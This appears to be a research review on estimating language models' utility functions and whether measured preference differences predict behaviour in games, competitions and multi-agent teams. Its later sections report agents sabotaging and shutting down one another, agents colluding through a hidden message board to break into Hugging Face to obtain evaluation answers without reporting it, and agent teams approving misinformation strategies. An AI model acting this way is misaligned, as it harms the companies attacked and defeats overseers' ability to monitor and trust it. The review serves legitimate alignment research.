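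Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of units. Multiplying the column player's payoffs by three changes nobody's preferences, but it swaps the two standards' recommendations. Stravinsky now has the highest total (8 against 7), and the worse-off player does better at Bach (3 against 2). The product still favours the coin flip, because rescaling a player's payoffs multiplies every product by the same factor.

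Stastny and colleagues trained AI agents on repeated versions of this game and the prisoner's dilemma, and on two games in which agents collect coins on a grid. They then paired agents that had trained separately. In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary coin game, which have one obvious way to cooperate, the agents typically cooperated. In the concert game and a coin game with unequal benefits, they did slightly worse if they followed the same standard of fairness and much worse if they followed different ones. In the unequal coin game, some agents treated a partner's attempt at fairness as cheating and punished it.

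A principal could get a bad result even from an agent that shares its goals, as with the loyal agents who claimed $1 for a suitcase. Stastny and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving each agent a set of acceptable standards and letting it switch when it noticed its partner following a different one. In the concert game, coordination then failed only if the two agents' sets had no standard in common.

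However, an agent that accepts either standard will end up following the one preferred by a partner that accepts only one. Each principal therefore has a reason to make its agent stubborn, and two stubborn agents may get nothing. The experiments also gave the agents full knowledge of each other's rewards, whereas real negotiators would first have to work out whether a partner had a different idea of fairness or was pretending to.

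### What else a prediction needs

The principal and the agent from the running example, with utilities of (3, 1, −1, −3) and (1, 3, −3, −1) for outcomes A to D, have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose they have to agree on an outcome, and D happens if they don't. To predict the result, we need to know which options are available, because both prefer A to C but they disagree about whether A is better than B.

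We also need to know how much power each party has. The agent would accept up to a 50% risk of D to get B instead of A, while the principal would accept at most a 33% risk of D to get A instead of B. This gives the agent the stronger position, and the comparison doesn't depend on how either party's utility is scaled.

The agent's advantage helps it only if the principal knows about it. A principal that thinks the agent is bluffing may hold out for A until both end up with D. The two could instead flip a coin between A and B, but they would need a way to stop the loser from demanding another flip.

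## Estimating the utility functions of language models

All the calculations so far have started from known utilities, but a language model's utilities have to be estimated. A language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and that developers then train to act as an assistant. Researchers ask it to choose between pairs of outcomes, then work out which utilities would best explain its choices.

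### From choices to utilities

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) describes two outcomes to a language model, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak, and asks it to answer only "A" or "B". A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The paper therefore asks each question 20 times, 10 times with each outcome first, and records how often the model picks each outcome.

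They then fit a random-utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies a little each time the question comes up. In the version they use, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of outcome *x* follows a bell curve with mean *μ*(*x*) and variance *σ*²(*x*). The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = *Φ*( [*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)] )

where *Φ*(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The means are the model's estimated utilities.

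Here is a small example with invented choices. To keep it simple, suppose every variance is 1/2, so that the square root is 1.

| Comparison | Times chosen, out of 20 | Gap in utility this implies | Gap after fitting | Chance after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less poverty over a kayak | 18 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 89% |
| A kayak over $10 | 14 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Less poverty over $10 | 19 | 1.64 | 1.70 | 96% |

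The first two gaps add up to 1.81, but the third comparison implies a gap of 1.64, so no set of utilities fits all three exactly. Spreading the mismatch evenly over the three gaps gives utilities of 0.98 for less poverty, −0.25 for the kayak and −0.72 for $10. A real fit also estimates the variances.

The sizes of these gaps come from the inconsistency of the model's answers, whereas those for the traveller choosing between cities came from lotteries. If the model had picked less poverty all 20 times, the first comparison would show only that the gap was large relative to the noise. Mazeika and colleagues note in the conference version of their paper that choices without lotteries determine only an ordinal utility function. The angle between two models' utilities depends on the sizes of the gaps, so it is meaningful only if those sizes are.

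There is some evidence that language models value lotteries at their expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries among the options and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the expected utility of its prizes. The average gap between the two was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between the gap and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

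### What *Utility Engineering* found

The main experiment used 500 outcomes and 23 models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary. Mazeika and colleagues asked each model about only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, favouring pairs whose estimated utilities were close and outcomes they had rarely compared. That still took about 179,000 answers per model. They then tested the fitted utilities on randomly chosen pairs left out of the fit.

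The utilities predicted 92% of these choices for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 50% for a program that answered at random. GPT-4o picked its preferred option 90% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the random program (above 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split exactly 10–10). For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes violated transitivity. Across models, the utilities' accuracy correlated with MMLU scores at 0.76.

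Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs of these utilities outside the paired choices, in two tests. Simple linear formulas could predict the utilities from the larger models' internal activity, but not from the smallest models'. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

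The most striking results were exchange rates between lives in different countries. These came from fitting the utility of saving *N* lives in each country as *a* ln *N* + *b*, then calculating how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that about 10 American lives were worth one Japanese life. Arctotherium's follow-up, *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, uses a similar method and quotes a rate of roughly 20 American lives to one Nigerian life.

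The formula can turn modest preferences into extreme exchange rates. Suppose *a* is 0.2 for two countries and their values of *b* differ by 0.46. If the number of lives were equal, the model would choose the favoured country only 68% of the time, using the variances from the small example, but the exchange rate would be 10 to 1, because ln 10 × 0.2 = 0.46. If *a* were 0.1, the rate would be 100 to 1. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives will therefore seem to value some countries' people far more than others'.

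### What a high cosine between two models shows

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated the cosine between the utility vectors of every pair of models. More capable models had more similar utilities. The spread of utilities among models with neighbouring MMLU scores also fell as those scores rose, with a correlation of −0.98. They call this trend "utility convergence" and suggest that it comes from training on overlapping data. The most capable model in the comparison was GPT-4o, so the trend may not extend to current systems.

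Some of the convergence could come from less noisy measurement. If two models have identical underlying utilities, but half of the variance in each fitted vector is independent noise, the fitted vectors will have a correlation of 0.5. With 10% noise, the correlation will be 0.9. Since smaller models answer less consistently, their utilities could look less similar even if their underlying preferences were as close as those of larger models.

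Whether the cosine is high also depends on the list of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues' list includes outcomes that almost any assistants would agree about, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth, gifts of money and hours of tedious work. Suppose two models have identical utilities for 450 outcomes and exactly opposite ones for 50 political proposals. If both sets of utilities average zero and the political ones have half the standard deviation of the others, the cosine is 0.95, although the models disagree completely about the political proposals.

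Many of the outcomes also describe different events depending on which agent is asked, as when Francis and Charles each wanted Milan for himself. Of the 20 examples that Mazeika and colleagues print, 12 begin with "You", such as "You receive $500,000". The same problem affects any comparison between a model and a person, and is especially serious for an outcome like "You stop an attempt to shut you down".

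Mazeika and colleagues point out that models may also start from different assumptions about the world. A model that believes someone has already cured cancer might assign little utility to the news of a cure. They found that these differences caused little distortion in practice, but suggest giving all models the same starting assumptions.

### Order, wording and the missing neutral option

Models sometimes answer "A" whichever outcome comes first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but when they changed the sum to $1,000 or $10,000, its choice depended on the outcomes rather than their order. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50% preference, and the utilities then predicted the models' choices much better. However, a habit of picking "A" could also override a weak preference,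 which averaging would then hide.

The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed highly correlated when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typos or changed the labels. The utilities also stayed stable when the questions followed long passages of unrelated programming work.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability when they asked five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of the answer's text, often shifted responses by more than the standard deviation between countries. In another test, models compared job applicants' cover letters, and the models' preferences changed when they had to give reasons first.

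These results are compatible, because small shifts in utility barely affect a correlation over very different outcomes. If rewording randomly shifts the utilities by a fifth of their spread, the correlation between the two versions is still 0.98. The overall ranking can therefore be reliable even when preferences between similar outcomes are not.

Khan and colleagues also used GPT-4o to repeat the comparison of lives in 11 countries. They found unequal preferences when it had to favour one side, as Mazeika and colleagues had, but it answered "No preference" for every pair of countries when that option was available. They concluded that the unequal values may come from the format of the question.

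Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny ranking lives if asked directly, and training could well produce such a denial. So the neutral answers don't prove that the model would treat everyone equally if it had to choose. But they undermine the claim that it has a strong preference about nationality, because a forced choice can turn even a trivial preference into a consistent ranking.

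### Do newer models have coherent preferences?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They used separate lists of religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average and at least 89% for every model and list.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a stricter test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. If a model's preferences are coherent, making an outcome more attractive should never make the model choose it less often over the same alternative.

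When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the more attractive one 97% of the time. But in the comparisons with other statements, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences had no reversals. This table shows the percentage without reversals for the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
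|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made most of these models more coherent, but size predicted coherence poorly. GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), which reviews research on this question, still concludes that coherence improves with scale, and adds that developers increasingly train models directly for coherence.

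A pass rate of 59.5% is better than it looks, because one reversal in six steps is enough to fail the test. If reversals were independent, this rate would correspond to a reversal in about 8% of steps, which is compatible with utilities that predict more than 90% of choices. The models' preferences seem coherent enough to rank most outcomes roughly, but not to settle close comparisons. They were also much less coherent about religion and personal freedom than about saving lives and species, so the utilities can be unreliable on some topics even when their overall accuracy is high.

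### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state in answer to general questions with their decisions in detailed scenarios. Even small changes to a scenario can alter a model's decision. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports that models sometimes decided everyday dilemmas differently when the question named the values behind each option, though larger models were typically more consistent.

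How closely the two kinds of preference match depends heavily on which answers the models are allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, twice for 24 models, once from direct comparisons of the values and once from choices in 3,000 dilemmas.

When the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the direct comparisons, they did so at least 48% of the time. Excluding those answers raised the rank correlation between the two rankings from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. But when neutral answers were also available in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure this indecision instead of discarding it.

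Choices in written dilemmas are still answers to hypothetical questions. Zhou and Ackerman therefore tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, an incident report or a translation for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

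The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The method could detect differences in quality, since urging the models to do their best produced a win rate of 76.8%. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences in paired choices aren't evidence of goals that motivate a model elsewhere.

That conclusion is reasonable for incentives of this size, but the test may not have included stronger ones. In three of the four lists, even the least preferred outcome was saving lives, so the models had little reason to do worse work. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no outcome at stake. So the promised consequences can affect the quality of the work, although this may come from a trained aversion to helping with harm rather than from a general utility function.

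### One utility function or several

Fitting a utility function to a language model requires choosing a context, even if it is only a question with no instructions. Different instructions can produce very different utilities from the same model. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. Its utilities when answering as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 (an angle of 11°) with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 (83°) with its utilities as Donald Trump.

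One could reply that the model was only acting, and that its usual assistant character has the real preferences. GPT-4o's utilities are stable across languages and after programming work, which somewhat supports this view. However, *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* reports that current models' characters drift during long conversations and tasks, and that models comply more readily with harmful requests the further they are from their default character. An estimate from bare questions may therefore be wrong about the situations where a principal most needs it.

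It is safer to attribute a fitted utility function to a model in a particular context than to the model itself. To compare two models, one could fit a utility function to each in several contexts and check whether the angle between the two models' functions is larger than the angles between the same model's functions in different contexts. If it isn't, the comparison doesn't establish that the models differ.

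### Whose utility function counts as the principal's

Measuring individual alignment also requires a utility function for the principal. Mazeika and colleagues took one from a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B played six American citizens, with profiles based on census data and a randomly assigned party. Mazeika and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the share of the six who chose each outcome. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73% to 91%.

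This shows that training can change a model's fitted utilities, but no humans took part in the assembly. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this and call the experiment a proof of concept. They also instructed simulated Democrats not to "assume far left ideologies" and simulated Republicans not to "assume moderate ideologies", which probably moved the assembly to the right.

Khan and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt such simulations. They told models to answer survey questions as people from particular countries would, and compared the answers with real responses from 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were about six times as far from the human responses as the countries' responses were from each other. A better method of writing the instructions reduced this ratio to about two.

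Even with real citizens, vote shares would be a poor substitute for a principal's utilities. In a random-utility model, choosing an outcome half the time means indifference, but a three–three split in an assembly may mean that everyone cares intensely and half favor each side. A model trained to match the votes would treat a bitterly disputed policy like one that nobody cares about.

Averaging can also hide the fact that a system serves some parties much better than others. Suppose a user asks an AI system to write an advertisement. These are invented utilities for the user, the system's developer, the people who will read the advertisement, and the system itself:

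| Outcome | User | Developer | Readers | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated advertisement | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Accurate and persuasive | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Accurate but dull | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The system refuses | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The system's utility has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's, 0.8 with the developer's and 0 with the readers'. If the principal's utility is the sum of the three parties' utilities, the system's correlation with the principal is 0.78, which doesn't show that its correlation with the readers is 0. Yet if the system can choose freely, it writes the accurate and persuasive advertisement, which leaves the user and the readers with the same regret of 1. The readers have more reason than the user to worry about losing that option, because the system would then choose the exaggerated advertisement.

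## Whether measured differences predict how AI systems behave

The angle between an AI system's utility function and its principal's is useful if it helps predict what the system will do. To test this, researchers would have to measure the angle, then record the system's behaviour in a different setting and check whether the angle predicts that behaviour better than a simpler predictor does.

Researchers need to measure differences before observing behaviour because changing the outcome weights can move a correlation almost anywhere between −1 and 1. Someone who already knows how two systems behaved can therefore find weights that fit. If the utilities are estimated from the same choices they are tested on, the test shows only that they describe those choices. A measure that correctly predicts 80% of a system's moves in a game does worse than always guessing "cooperate" if the system cooperates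 90% of the time.

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have measured how far an AI system's preferences differ from another agent's and then tested whether that difference predicts the system's behaviour. The closest studies measure one system's preferences and test whether they predict its behaviour in other settings, without comparing them with anyone else's. If a system's preferences don't predict its behaviour, a measure of difference calculated from them, such as an angle, probably won't either.

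### From questions to games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared language models' answers to 15 sets of questions, about dividing money and protecting the environment, with their play in three games. In the first game, players contribute to a public good. In the second, they contribute to avert a possible loss, and in the third they draw on a shared resource that can collapse. Every outcome consists of the model's own earnings *X*, its partner's earnings *Y* and an effect on the environment *E*, so a single utility function can cover both the questions and the games:

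*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *eE*

Here *m*, *q* and *e* are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings.

These weights are hard to infer from play. Suppose each token that a player contributes to the public good returns 0.4 tokens to that player and gives the partner 0.8. A model that values only the two players' money should contribute if *a* is above 43%. But if the partner copies the model's previous move, a selfish model that plans ahead will also contribute in every round except the last, because it loses 0.6 now and gains 0.8 in the next round. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate the weights together with how far ahead a model plans, how reliably it picks its best option and how often it repeats itself.

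Preferences estimated from the questions didn't consistently predict play in the games. Estimates from one game did help to predict play in the others, although some of this may come from habits such as repeating a move. Each model also played under 24 different descriptions of what it should care about. Someone who knew that a model had been told to care only about its own earnings could predict a lot about its play without measuring anything. Because the partner always followed a fixed rule that the model knew in advance, the experiment can't show whether two agents with similar utilities cooperate.

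Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, in which models wrote no better for outcomes they preferred, comes close to a proper test. They measured utilities first and compared their effect with that of simple instructions. Weak incentives seem unlikely to explain the result, because the effect didn't grow with the gap in utility between the two outcomes, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. By contrast, in 61% of comparisons, entries from a model told that it was "world-class" beat entries from the same model told that it was "skilled".

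A model's preferences may predict the advice it gives better than they predict its performance on tasks. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Katarina Slama and colleagues found earlier in 2026 that models' preferences matched their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Personality-style questionnaires have predicted behaviour less well. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality had weak positive or even negative correlations with their behaviour. The scores also changed when the answer options were reversed, and scores that unstable are unlikely to predict behaviour well.

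### Value rankings and risky choices

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's values could give early warning of dangerous behaviour. Its method, LitmusValues, ranks 16 values, such as privacy, care and truthfulness, by a model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated the results of promising medical trials and must decide whether to hide this so that the trials can continue. When a model picks an action, the values behind that action count as beating the values behind the other one. The system used to rate chess players turns these wins and losses into a ranking.

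The ranking of values that models give when asked directly is very different from the one their choices reveal. The correlation between the two was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models put privacy 14th when asked and first in their choices.

Chiu and colleagues report that actions associated with truthfulness were only 0.22 times as likely as other actions to involve seeking power, while actions associated with creativity were 2.89 times as likely. Actions associated with care were nearly twice as likely as others to risk violating someone's privacy. However, another language model labeled the same actions with both values and risks. An action labeled "truthfulness" will rarely also be labeled "deception", whichever model chooses it. The figures describe which values and risks occur together in the dilemmas, but they don't test a prediction about what a model will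 do elsewhere.

A second analysis comes closer to a proper test by comparing the value rankings of 28 models with their scores on HarmBench, a separate benchmark of whether models go along with harmful requests, such as help with cybercrime. Six of the 16 values correlated significantly with safety on HarmBench, with correlations ranging from −0.55 for sustainability to 0.51 for privacy. Chance alone would produce about one significant result among 16 values, and only the sustainability correlation would survive a standard correction for testing that many.

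Many of the models also come from the same few developers, so they aren't 28 independent pieces of evidence. A developer that trains its models hard to refuse harmful requests may also train them to protect privacy, and the correlation would appear even if neither affected the other. The main results don't show whether value rankings predict HarmBench scores better than a model's developer and size do, so they don't rule out this explanation.

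### The same game in different units

Experimenters can also set the payoffs, as they have with people, and watch how language models play. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The penalties were 2 each if both cooperated, 6 each if both defected, and 0 for the defector and 10 for the cooperator if they chose differently. The game has a harmony of −0.69 and a Rapoport's *K* of 0.4, the same as in the standard example.

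They then multiplied every penalty by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This changes neither the harmony nor *K*, so any measure that ignores arbitrary units predicts equal cooperation at every scale. These are the lowest and highest cooperation rates for each model across the ten scales:

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
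| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

All five models changed their behavior by more than chance would explain. The stated penalties may not be a model's whole utility function, since it might also dislike betraying a partner. But a fixed dislike of betrayal would matter most when the penalties were tiny, so it would predict the most cooperation at the smallest scales, whereas Grok and GPT cooperated least there.

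Instructions about character didn't work as expected either. At every scale, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative", and at the two smallest scales all five models did. Han and colleagues say their data don't explain this. The game's story is a criminal interrogation, so some models may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police.

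### What a model believes about its partner

Cooperation can also go from never to always while the payoffs stay the same. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model that its similarity to the other player was 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, without having measured it.

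Six of the nine models never cooperated at a score of 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached a point somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of games at a score of 80%, but went back to defecting at higher scores. The cooperation rates are rough because there were only ten games at each score.

The models' written reasoning suggests that most were trying to do well for themselves and treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. They differed on what the other player would do otherwise. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a model that expects the other player to defect otherwise should cooperate if the score is above 33%. If it expects the other player to make the opposite choice otherwise, the threshold is 71%. A model that treats the other player's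 choice as independent of its own should defect even at 100%, and GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason this way.

The score in these experiments describes how similar the players' decisions are, not how similar their goals are. Two players who care only about their own payoffs have opposed interests in much of the game, but they can still cooperate if each expects the other to reason as it does. Kundu and colleagues also varied the payoffs and found that the models' behaviour changed fairly predictably. So payoffs matter, but predicting cooperation also requires knowing what a model believes about its partner and how it reasons from that belief. The belief needn't be accurate to affect behaviour, since Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores based on random noise.

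### A small difference in instructions

Small differences in instructions can also lead to serious conflict. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, put several Claude agents to work on the same software. Their instructions differed only in which programming language to convert it to. The agents tried to stop one another and shut one another down, and sometimes escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

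As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose the software can end up in the first language, in the second, or broken. Two human owners who prefer different languages might value these outcomes at (10, 9, 0) and (9, 10, 0), which have a correlation of 0.98. If each agent cares only about finishing the conversion it was told to do, the agents' utilities are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with a correlation of −0.5. The instructions left out the owners' shared interest in working software, which was the main reason not to fight, so measuring the owners' preferences would not have predicted the conflict.

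### Groups built from one model

A team whose agents share one goal can also behave differently from any of its members. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model, using 12 tasks. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal, for example to raise a regional bank's profits. These tasks came from real cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. The other two were software tasks. One was to recommend news articles when false stories attracted more views, and the other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis when treatment cost eight times as much as sending them home.

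With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. For the proposals, "ethics" meant following the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score, but this explained only 22% of the ethics gap. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals less ethical, at 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

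Dividing up the work seems to be part of the reason. Agents that saw the whole proposal usually thought about who might get hurt, while agents that only prepared financial projections didn't. Some agents raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In the news task, one agent devised a strategy that spread as much misinformation as possible, and a second agent approved it despite having designed a more balanced one itself.

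Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. This table shows the average score of teams minus that of single agents, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

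The gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and the hospital but stayed the same for news. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, mostly showed no such gap. However, GPT-4.1's ethics scores were low even for single agents, and GPT-5-mini had trouble with practical steps such as formatting emails.

A utility function fitted to Opus 4.1 with bare questions would be the same for the single agent and every member of the team, so it couldn't predict how the team's behavior differs from the single agent's. Fitting a separate function to each role would still miss the effect of ignored emails. Which system is better aligned also depends on whose utility function counts as the principal's. The team is better aligned than the single agent with a client who cares only about profit, but worse aligned with Anthropic or the bank's customers.

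Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, propose that teams of agents fail because every agent follows much the same general goal from its training, whatever its role. Suppose a writer and a checker take the same action 95% of the time. If their jobs always call for different actions, then in at least 95% of cases at least one of them is wrong. Ye and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for agents with similar beliefs about their roles. However, the step from similar beliefs to similar actions can fail if an agent always picks its best option, because a tiny difference in belief can change its choice when two options are nearly tied.

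Ye and colleagues then gave agents feedback on how well their actions fitted their roles. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, feedback from a small model trained for the purpose raised the team's accuracy from 61% to 71% on chemistry problems and from 11% to 36% on data analysis. When Claude provided its own feedback, accuracy in one mathematics competition fell from 40% to 17%. They never measured the agents' utilities. Good feedback would also help an agent that had the right goal but made mistakes, so the gains are only weak evidence that wrong goals caused the failures.

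### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to work independently, but Anderson reports that they coordinated through a hidden message board. Some decided to continue because others were already taking part. When he wrote in late August, there was no evidence that any agent had tried to stop or report the attack.

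In the delegation games of Sourbut and colleagues, better cooperation between agents raises the limit on what their principals can gain, but only if the agents want roughly what the principals want. In this case, the agents cooperated well with one another and badly harmed the interests of the company they worked for. A measure of how similar the agents' goals were to one another's would have been reassuring, even though it doesn't compare those goals with the company's.

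A general utility function, fitted to choices between outcomes such as less poverty and a kayak, probably wouldn't have predicted the break-in either. Anderson attributes the attack to the goal of getting the answers to the evaluation, which arose from the task, rather than to a goal the agents would pursue everywhere. A model could consistently rank "an AI system breaks into a company" near the bottom of a list of outcomes and still do it while trying to get a high score. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring and used models with weaker refusals for the evaluation, so utilities measured on the public versions might not have applied. If all the agents ran on the same model, one utility function would give the same prediction for every agent, whether or not that agent joined the attack.

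A narrower measure, the share of single agents that try to cheat on similar tests, might have been more useful. Anderson thinks that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, this share would have been a simple predictor of which evaluations were risky. It would still have underestimated the damage, because agents on the board shared attack methods that many of them might not have found alone.
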